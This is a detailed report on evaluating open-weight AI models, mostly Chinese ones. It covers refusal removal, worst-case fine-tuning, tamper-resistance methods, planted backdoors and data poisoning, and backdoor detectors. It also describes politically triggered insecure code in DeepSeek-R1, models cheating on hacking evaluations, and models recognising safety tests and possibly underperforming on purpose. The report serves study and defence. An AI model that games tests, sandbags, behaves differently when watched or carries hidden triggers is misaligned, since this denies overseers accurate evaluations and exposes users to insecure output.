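| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About six weeks |
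| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month or less |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Same day | 17 July 2026 or later | At least 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Results came four days before the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 (planned date) | 8 December 2026 | About 34 days |

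Testing is only part of the delay. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. But the published assessment gives Zhipu's market value as of 17 July, so it can't have come out before then.

Since late 2025, CAISI has usually reported on a model about a month after its release. The wait for R1 was unusually long, partly because CAISI tested it together with two later models. CAISI reported on V4 Pro within a month, so buyers got the warning sooner, but the report covered capability and cost and left out hijacking and refusals.

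The laboratories tested K3 before its weights came out, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their hacking tests. They had to estimate K3's overall hacking level from ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

Zhipu left a similar gap in August 2026. It said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks would be enough for a test like the one on K3, if the developer gave outsiders the access they needed.

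### How much effort the testers made

A successful attack on a range shows that a model can break into a network, at least under those conditions, but a failed attack doesn't show that it can't, because stronger elicitation might have brought the skill out. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt recommended by Zhipu that only told the model how to lay out its answer. Criminals and foreign agencies who have the weights can look for such improvements for as long as they like.

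UK AISI acknowledged in July that it had not looked for ways to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and that its results probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI used the same standard agent software and token budgets for different models, which makes the ranking fairer but may keep each model from performing at its best. CAISI also did not remove the models' trained refusals or test versions from which others had removed them.

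Cheating can inflate a model's scores. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a mistake in the test may get credit for a skill it lacks, although finding such a mistake can take some hacking skill.

Cost comparisons depend even more on which rival model is chosen. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close to it in both price and public benchmark scores. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a company choosing a cheap model for routine work, while UK AISI's is more useful for estimating what a hacking campaign would cost.

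### Whether the testers' governments influence the results

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests supported the claim that DeepSeek's models were behind American models and easier to misuse, but they did not show that a model is dangerous because it is foreign. GLM-5.2's results on hijacking are evidence against that idea.

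An evaluator with a stake in the results could also be tempted to make Chinese models look weak, to promote American products, or dangerous, to win support for restrictions. CAISI's results do not consistently serve either aim. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on most benchmarks, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, and that K3 was far behind in hacking. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. This agreement is useful but not fully independent, because the two bodies work closely together.

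Outsiders can check some of the work. ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's weights are public, so a university could repeat CAISI's test of that model. It would need Anthropic's and OpenAI's help to repeat the tests of the American models, because CAISI used versions with the external safeguards turned off. For K3, it would not know which American models to ask for. Outsiders also cannot repeat the private benchmarks, whose questions are withheld to keep them out of training data. Political interest is therefore more likely to have affected the choice of models, comparisons and headlines than the scores.

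### Whether open weights explain the poor refusals

DeepSeek's 94% response rate in 2025 has at least two possible explanations. Developers of open-weight models might be unable to train refusals that hold up, or DeepSeek might not have tried very hard. OpenAI's gpt-oss helps distinguish between these explanations because it has open weights but comes from an American developer that invests heavily in safety training.

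The American reference models responded to an average of 8% of the malicious requests. If gpt-oss was one of the four models in that average, its own rate was at most 32%, even if the other three refused everything, which is far below 94%. So a developer can release an open-weight model that doesn't comply with nearly everything, and most of the difference in this test probably came from how the developers trained their models. The hijacking result supports this less clearly because CAISI compared those results with American "frontier" models, a label that may exclude gpt-oss.

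The result for GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion, since this Chinese open-weight model refused most plainly malicious hacking questions. It still answered more of the biology questions than the American models did, but those were closed models tested with their developers' external filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without external filters, as a company hosting it privately would. Adding gpt-oss to the biology test would show how much of the gap comes from the missing filters and how much from Zhipu's training.

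If someone ran a private copy to attack a bank, the model's only safeguard would be its training to refuse harmful requests. Neither GLM-5.2 nor K3.1 Pro refused any of the hacking tasks that most resembled real work.

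## Why testing the published model does not settle what it can become

CAISI and UK AISI tested the Chinese models as their developers had published them, but people who download the weights do not have to use that version. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. With more money, someone can also train a model to be better at a dangerous task. For an open-weight model, what matters is therefore the greatest harm that any affordable modification would make possible:

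W(b) = the highest H(m) among all versions m that someone with budget b could make

Here H(m) is the harm that version m makes possible, which testers approximate with scores on dangerous tasks. The published model is one of the versions and costs nothing to make, so W(b) can't be lower than its score. Testing the published model therefore gives a lower bound on W(b) but doesn't show how much higher the true value is.

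Testers can raise the bound by modifying the model themselves and keeping the highest score. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, calls this a necessary step before an open release. It describes such tests as giving a tighter upper bound, which is too generous. The result is still a lower bound, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged about its own experiments, because someone else may find a modification the testers did not try.

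Any assessment of what a published model can become has to specify the budget of whoever modifies it, because someone with enough money could train an equally capable model from scratch, and the release would make little difference to them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. These groups also help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, which ordinary users can then download without skill or money of their own.

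Closed models can also be changed after testing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and that restricting open weights would leave that route open. This is a fair reason not to assume closed models are safe. But a company that sells fine-tuning controls the service and can withdraw it if a test turns out to have missed something.

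### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst case by training the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

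The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good answers. In one round of training, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it on specialist biology questions, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking practice puzzles, with access to a computer terminal.

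The study compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its label for a model that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

| Area | Effect of the extra training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | One point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the others; usually the best of the open models, by small margins |
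| Hacking puzzles | A slight gain, within the margin of error | Below o3 |
| Simulated networks | None | Every model, including o3, failed without hints |

Extra training probably did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking because the model had never refused the hacking tasks. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to fix in earlier training. The finding that extra training did little may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are much better at long tasks.

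According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the findings contributed to the decision to release the original model.

OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, so the outside review matters. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the method under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's urgent requests included clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the modified gpt-oss came to High capability.

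METR also noted that an attacker might not have to start from gpt-oss as OpenAI released it. If a biology start-up heavily retrained the model for its own work and published the new weights, an attacker could start from that more capable version. OpenAI had left this case out of the study's scope.

Few developers have done anything similar. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Since then, the American start-up Thinking Machines has run one on its Inkling models, the first of which it released in July 2026. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling early. The company's account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests performed about as well on dangerous tasks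 as existing open models, but it gives no scores. It describes removing refusals but not the kind of specialist training that OpenAI added.

No Chinese developer appears to have published a study testing a deliberately modified version of its model. Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tried the model before the public did, but report no results from a modified version.

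### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer might reduce the worst-case risk by ensuring the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from UK AISI, tested this by training several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text.

The strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. It removed 8% to 9% of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless. A more selective version, used in the final stage, passed suspicious documents to a small AI classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and did as well as the unfiltered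 one on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 weight updates, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid those added safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models.

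Ten thousand steps takes little computing power. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. O'Brien and colleagues thought the main obstacle might be getting good training material. The fairly harmless research dataset they used, together with related material, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous one could be harder to assemble.

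A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information supplied to it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question about biological threats, it answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, at first prevented the model from using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

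This might matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. But a model may explain or combine papers that a novice could not understand. Casper and colleagues noted that nobody had tested how well large models with filtered knowledge perform on complex real tasks when they can search.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same reduction. The difference in method could explain this, because halving a dataset may leave many documents that teach the same facts. Model size could also explain it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, and a model that reasons much better might work out some of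 what its developer had removed.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A recipe or laboratory procedure may appear in relatively few documents, so it may be easier to remove. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming, as Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime do not depend on specialist facts, and experiments with filtering out toxic text have had mixed results.

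### Training a model to resist modification

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to undo the safeguards during training and adjusts the weights to make such attempts less successful. If this worked well, the results of testing the published model would be much closer to the worst case after further training.

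Later tests found that TAR struggled to withstand further training and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of such methods often report that a model resists thousands of training examples or more, but when other teams attack the same safeguards, the best ones last only several hundred training steps.

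Inventors of a defense may test it against too few attacks. To address this, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification, with 40 trials of each kind to find the most effective settings. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. The team scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including all five hardened ones, had a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

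*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes BECON, a newer method with narrower aims, which slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it. Protection weakened when the attacker trained for longer or changed the weights more aggressively. Under the strongest attacks, models protected with BECON, TAR and another 2024 method all showed similar levels of harmful behaviour. Greater resistance also tended to reduce the model's overall performance.

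A delay can still be useful if it makes the attack too expensive for most would-be attackers. But one team that succeeds can share the result with everyone else. Until a defense holds up against attackers who know about it, testers should assume that a determined user can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and should measure what the model can do without them.

### Tools, repeated attempts and later versions

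A test result can also become outdated even if nobody changes the weights. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Wallace and colleagues used simple software around the model and acknowledged that better tools, or a system that divides work among several agents, might have improved its performance further. Someone could publish such software a year after a test, and anyone with an old copy of the weights could use it.

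More computing at run time has a similar effect. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 64% of the time, but a test that allowed only five attempts would usually record a failure. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may never solve some of them, however many attempts it gets. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the professional-level hacking puzzles to solve 75% of them.

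Whether an attacker can use that many attempts depends on the target. Someone searching published code for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but on a bank's live network every failure risks setting off an alarm. Extra computing also doesn't always help. When OpenAI ran gpt-oss repeatedly on biology questions and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

The makers of derivative models may also change dangerous abilities without meaning to. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals, and a company that trains a model to find bugs in its own software may make it better at finding bugs in other people's. Through distillation, a model's outputs can also be used to train a different model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in Inkling's final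 training phase.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change in the training data, later training, design, tools or release method. This is sensible for a developer's own versions, but it does not cover the thousands of derivatives that other people publish. Casper and colleagues considered testing that many models an unsolved problem.

### What a thorough test would involve

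A rule requiring a worst-case test would have to specify which modifications the evaluator must try. Published research suggests four kinds of work, which differ greatly in cost.

| Work | Evidence on cost or time |
|---|---|
| Remove the refusals, then repeat the ordinary capability tests | A few thousand dollars of computing for the removal, by the House figure |
| Search for the most effective modification | Up to 360 trials per model in the study by Hossain and colleagues, mostly on small models |
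| Train the model further on a dangerous subject | 17 hours on two processors for a 6.9-billion-parameter model; suitable data could cost tens of thousands of dollars |
| Raise the model's ability as far as a skilled team can | A budget of at least a million dollars in OpenAI's scenario |

Costs for small models are a poor guide to costs for the largest ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and training a model usually takes much more memory than running it. The expense of training such a large model would stop many individual attackers, but not a state agency or a wealthy criminal group. Evaluators also need specialists who can write good tests in biology and hacking. They need secure computers too, because a successful test produces a more dangerous model than the one they started with.

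A team with the hardware ready could probably remove the refusals and repeat a few automated tests within a week. The full work would more likely take several weeks, since OpenAI allowed 14 business days just to act on reviewers' advice. CNAS's proposed deadline of 72 hours after release would leave time for a rough check at most.

For a foreign model, access is a harder problem than time. A developer may sell access before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but customers who can only send questions to a model can't modify it. To run a worst-case test before publication, an evaluator would need Moonshot to hand over the weights, offer fine-tuning, or train the model under the evaluator's direction.

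Even a thorough test leaves a judgement to make. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cautions that existing methods do not yet give a developer enough confidence to hold back a model, especially when competitors are releasing theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research goals, similarly treats rigorous worst-case estimates as an open problem. A law could require an evaluator to put a stated amount of effort into testing and report what it found, but it could not sensibly require proof that no dangerous version exists.

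### The margin over models people already have

Suppose a new open-weight model exceeds some fixed limit for hacking ability, but criminals can already download an equally capable one. Stopping the new release would protect almost nobody. For this reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests looking at marginal risk, meaning how much a release increases the danger beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. In the terms used above, the margin is

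W(b) for the new model − the highest W(b) among models already available

A comparison between models is fair only if testers put the same effort into each. OpenAI gave gpt-oss specialist training that it did not give the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage over them. It still found only a small advantage, which makes that finding more convincing.

The comparison with o3 could err in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested o3's biology skills with a version trained not to refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public model. Ordinary customers could not use that version. If o3's real safeguards stopped some attackers, the comparison understated what those attackers would gain from an equally capable open-weight model.

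Tse and colleagues would decide how much to test a new model by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter treatment. This is practical, but it is the wrong comparison for judging what a model offers someone who wants to avoid safeguards, because an open-weight model can trail the best closed models by months and still be far better than anything else available for download. Choosing a category can also be hard. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June but did worse than newer ones from OpenAI.

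The baseline also moves quickly. UK AISI estimates that open models are only months behind closed ones on hacking, so a large margin over the baseline in July may be gone by December. An evaluator's finding therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison.

Relying on the margin alone would create a loophole. If a rule allowed any model scoring no more than five points above the best one already available, ten releases, each three points better than the last, would all pass and together raise the available capability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about such gradual increases and recommended considering absolute risk as well. Regulators could compare each model with a baseline from a fixed date, or set a ceiling that no model may exceed, however small its improvement over the last. The ceiling would lose much of its value once any developer, in any country,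 published a model above it.

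## Hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss

Even if nobody modifies a published model, it may behave in ways that testers never see. The clearest example is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might write sound software for most customers but add a security hole whenever the prompt names a certain company. Testers would see nothing wrong unless one of their prompts named that company.

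Testers cannot find the trigger just by reading the weights, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers. They also cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-word phrases, which would take about 200,000 years to test at a million a second.

The developer has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor because it controls the training. An outsider could also plant one by getting documents into the training data, and a volunteer could do so by retraining a model and uploading the result.

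### What the cryptographic proofs cover

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly train the model to approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell that trick to applicants. The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank might have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

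If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can build the backdoor from a digital signature, a code that a program can easily check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model checks part of each application for a valid signature and changes its decision if it finds one. The bank has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature by trial and error. This method works for any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories.

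Hiding a backdoor from a bank that has the weights is harder. For this case, the researchers used a simple network of the form

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, and gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed while training sets the weights wᵢ. An honest company draws each gᵢ from a bell curve, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but conceals a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the cosines' signs and reverses the decision. To detect the tampering, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

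This proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that any real model has one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that when the tester has the weights, the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A large language model has many layers, and its developer normally trains all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept and left open whether this type of backdoor would survive further training.

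Later work extends the theory to more realistic networks with many layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that such a network can contain a backdoor that leaves even a tester with unlimited computing power almost unable to distinguish it from one without a backdoor. Their construction requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while the network's output hardly changes. That could help someone slip a forbidden image past a filter, but it would not make a chatbot write insecure code.

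*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extended the 2022 method to two modern kinds of image classifier. In one test on blood cell pictures, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 96% of the time, compared with 19% in a clean model, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 98%. For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that works in theory but depends on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical.

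These results rule out a general test that catches every possible backdoor in the types of network they cover. They provide little evidence about how easily testers could find a backdoor planted in a language model by ordinary training.

### Experiments with planted backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this kind of backdoor, and backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Training against bad behaviour that the researchers had provoked could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

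An outsider may need little text to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, UK AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

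The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The number needed did not grow with model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

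A Chinese or American developer that collects text from the web could therefore pick up a backdoor planted by someone else. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful attack might need more documents. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

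### How well detectors work

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find a backdoor. Weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights, is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, takes far more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

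The four best detectors perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones in one set, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Detectors for an earlier question-answering task lost little accuracy in a similar comparison, so the weakness isn't universal. It still matters because an attacker with many targets may not need a backdoor that works every time.

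TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms over what the programme called natural trojans, harmful shortcuts that a model learns without sabotage. For example, an image model trained on pictures in which cows always appear on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Someone could exploit such a shortcut, but finding one does not show that the developer intended it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits two common weaknesses of backdoors. A backdoored model tends to reveal fragments of the text used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Part of a trigger phrase is often enough to activate the behaviour, so the search is much smaller than the 200,000-year calculation suggests. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false-positive rate, but its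 announcement gave no figure. The scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code, which is one of the main dangers for a company using a coding model.

Triggers that depend on a subject or tone may be harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

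Other recent detectors differ in what they need. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looked for statistical outliers in the same kind of change. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needed no weights, because it repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does not need a clean version of the model for comparison.

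| Study | What it tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 47 backdoored and 320 clean updates | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Versions of SmolLM2, GPT-2 and Qwen | All | 2 of 6 clean models trained more slowly than usual; none after a correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Six fine-tuned open-weight models | Triggers in five of the six models, in about 2% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |
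| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Three backdoored and five clean models | No general detection rate | Clean models rated "suspicious" |

Detectors that compare weights before and after fine-tuning work best on derivative models. A buyer can compare a modified Qwen with Alibaba's original, for example, but has no trustworthy earlier version to compare the original with. If Alibaba had planted a backdoor in the original, both files would contain it, and the comparison would probably miss it.

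Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 113,000 published Qwen derivatives had backdoors, and a detector found 85% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. It would correctly flag 85 models and wrongly flag about 2,500, so only about one alarm in 30 would be real. The 85% figure comes from tests on a single kind of backdoor, which replaced the web address in a model's answer with another.

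### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-documented example of unexpected behaviour in a major Chinese model concerns the security of its code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 by running its published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, that had no bearing on the task. They sent each combination five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another AI model graded how secure the code was. When the company checked its grades against a person's for 85 responses, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

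R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt contained no such description, a relative increase of 43%. Its code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

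CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training R1 to follow them could have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. The association might then have spread to unrelated work such as coding, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike lacked the information to confirm it.

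R1 might also write worse code when a prompt contains any unusual or distracting detail. The published list of descriptions includes Tibet, Taiwan and the Islamic State but no obscure, politically neutral place, so it does not rule this out. Chance could also have inflated the Tibet figure, which comes from 250 responses and is one of many combinations. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for several sensitive terms. The AI grader's mistakes would create a false difference only if it judged code for these groups more harshly.

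A later report is closer to what worries American buyers. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the model was told the customer was a US defence contractor, its code was 19% more likely to be vulnerable. If that is a relative increase, a model that wrote vulnerable code 20% of the time would do so about 24% of the time for the contractor. This is not enough to show intent either.

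The cause matters little to a company that ends up with insecure software. Ordinary programming benchmarks rarely identify the customer, so they could miss the problem. A buyer can test for it cheaply by running the same tasks with and without its name, industry and country in the prompt.

### Whether anyone has found a deliberate backdoor

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major foreign open-weight model. In its fifth finding, the House Committee on Homeland Security warned about what evaluations may miss but did not accuse any developer of planting a backdoor.

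The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that none exists, because the published detectors have mostly been tried on much smaller models. However, a developer that published a backdoored model could not withdraw the file, and someone with a better detector might find the backdoor years later. The developer would then probably lose many of its foreign customers. A government that wanted access to a few valuable targets might still accept that risk.

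### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could also behave differently in the two settings, even without a secret trigger. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, identified the laboratory as Neo Research and reported that Kimi K2.6, which DoorDash has tested, could also tell when it was being evaluated.

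Testers can read a remark like V4 Pro's, but a model may also distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal activity of six open-weight models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using that activity alone. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

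A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The probe may partly detect differences in how people write test questions, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes the link between such internal signals and visible behaviour as an open question. It also cites a 2025 study that found larger models were more aware of tests, so the problem may grow as models get larger.

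If models do act on this awareness, they could distort test results in either direction. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. It might also agree to attack a practice network because it recognises nobody will get hurt, which would make its safeguards look worse than they are. In capability tests, the main concern is that a model might deliberately do badly. Testers can reduce these problems by making scenarios more realistic and by comparing behaviour with and without clues that reveal the test.

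### How much a clean inspection is worth

Open weights make hidden behaviour easier to investigate. Microsoft's backdoor scanner doesn't work on models available only through their developer's service, so customers of closed American models can't use it. Researchers with the weights can also study how a backdoor works inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal signals identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, and suppressing some of these signals could stop the switch. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and someone inspecting a newly released model would not.

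Access to the weights doesn't ensure that a backdoor can be removed either. Reese and colleagues concluded that existing methods can weaken a backdoor but cannot guarantee that it is completely gone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested checking the training process instead, using mathematical proofs that the developer followed agreed steps. For a foreign model, that would require the developer's cooperation during training. The proofs would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the 2022 backdoor designed to evade testers with the weights can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone.

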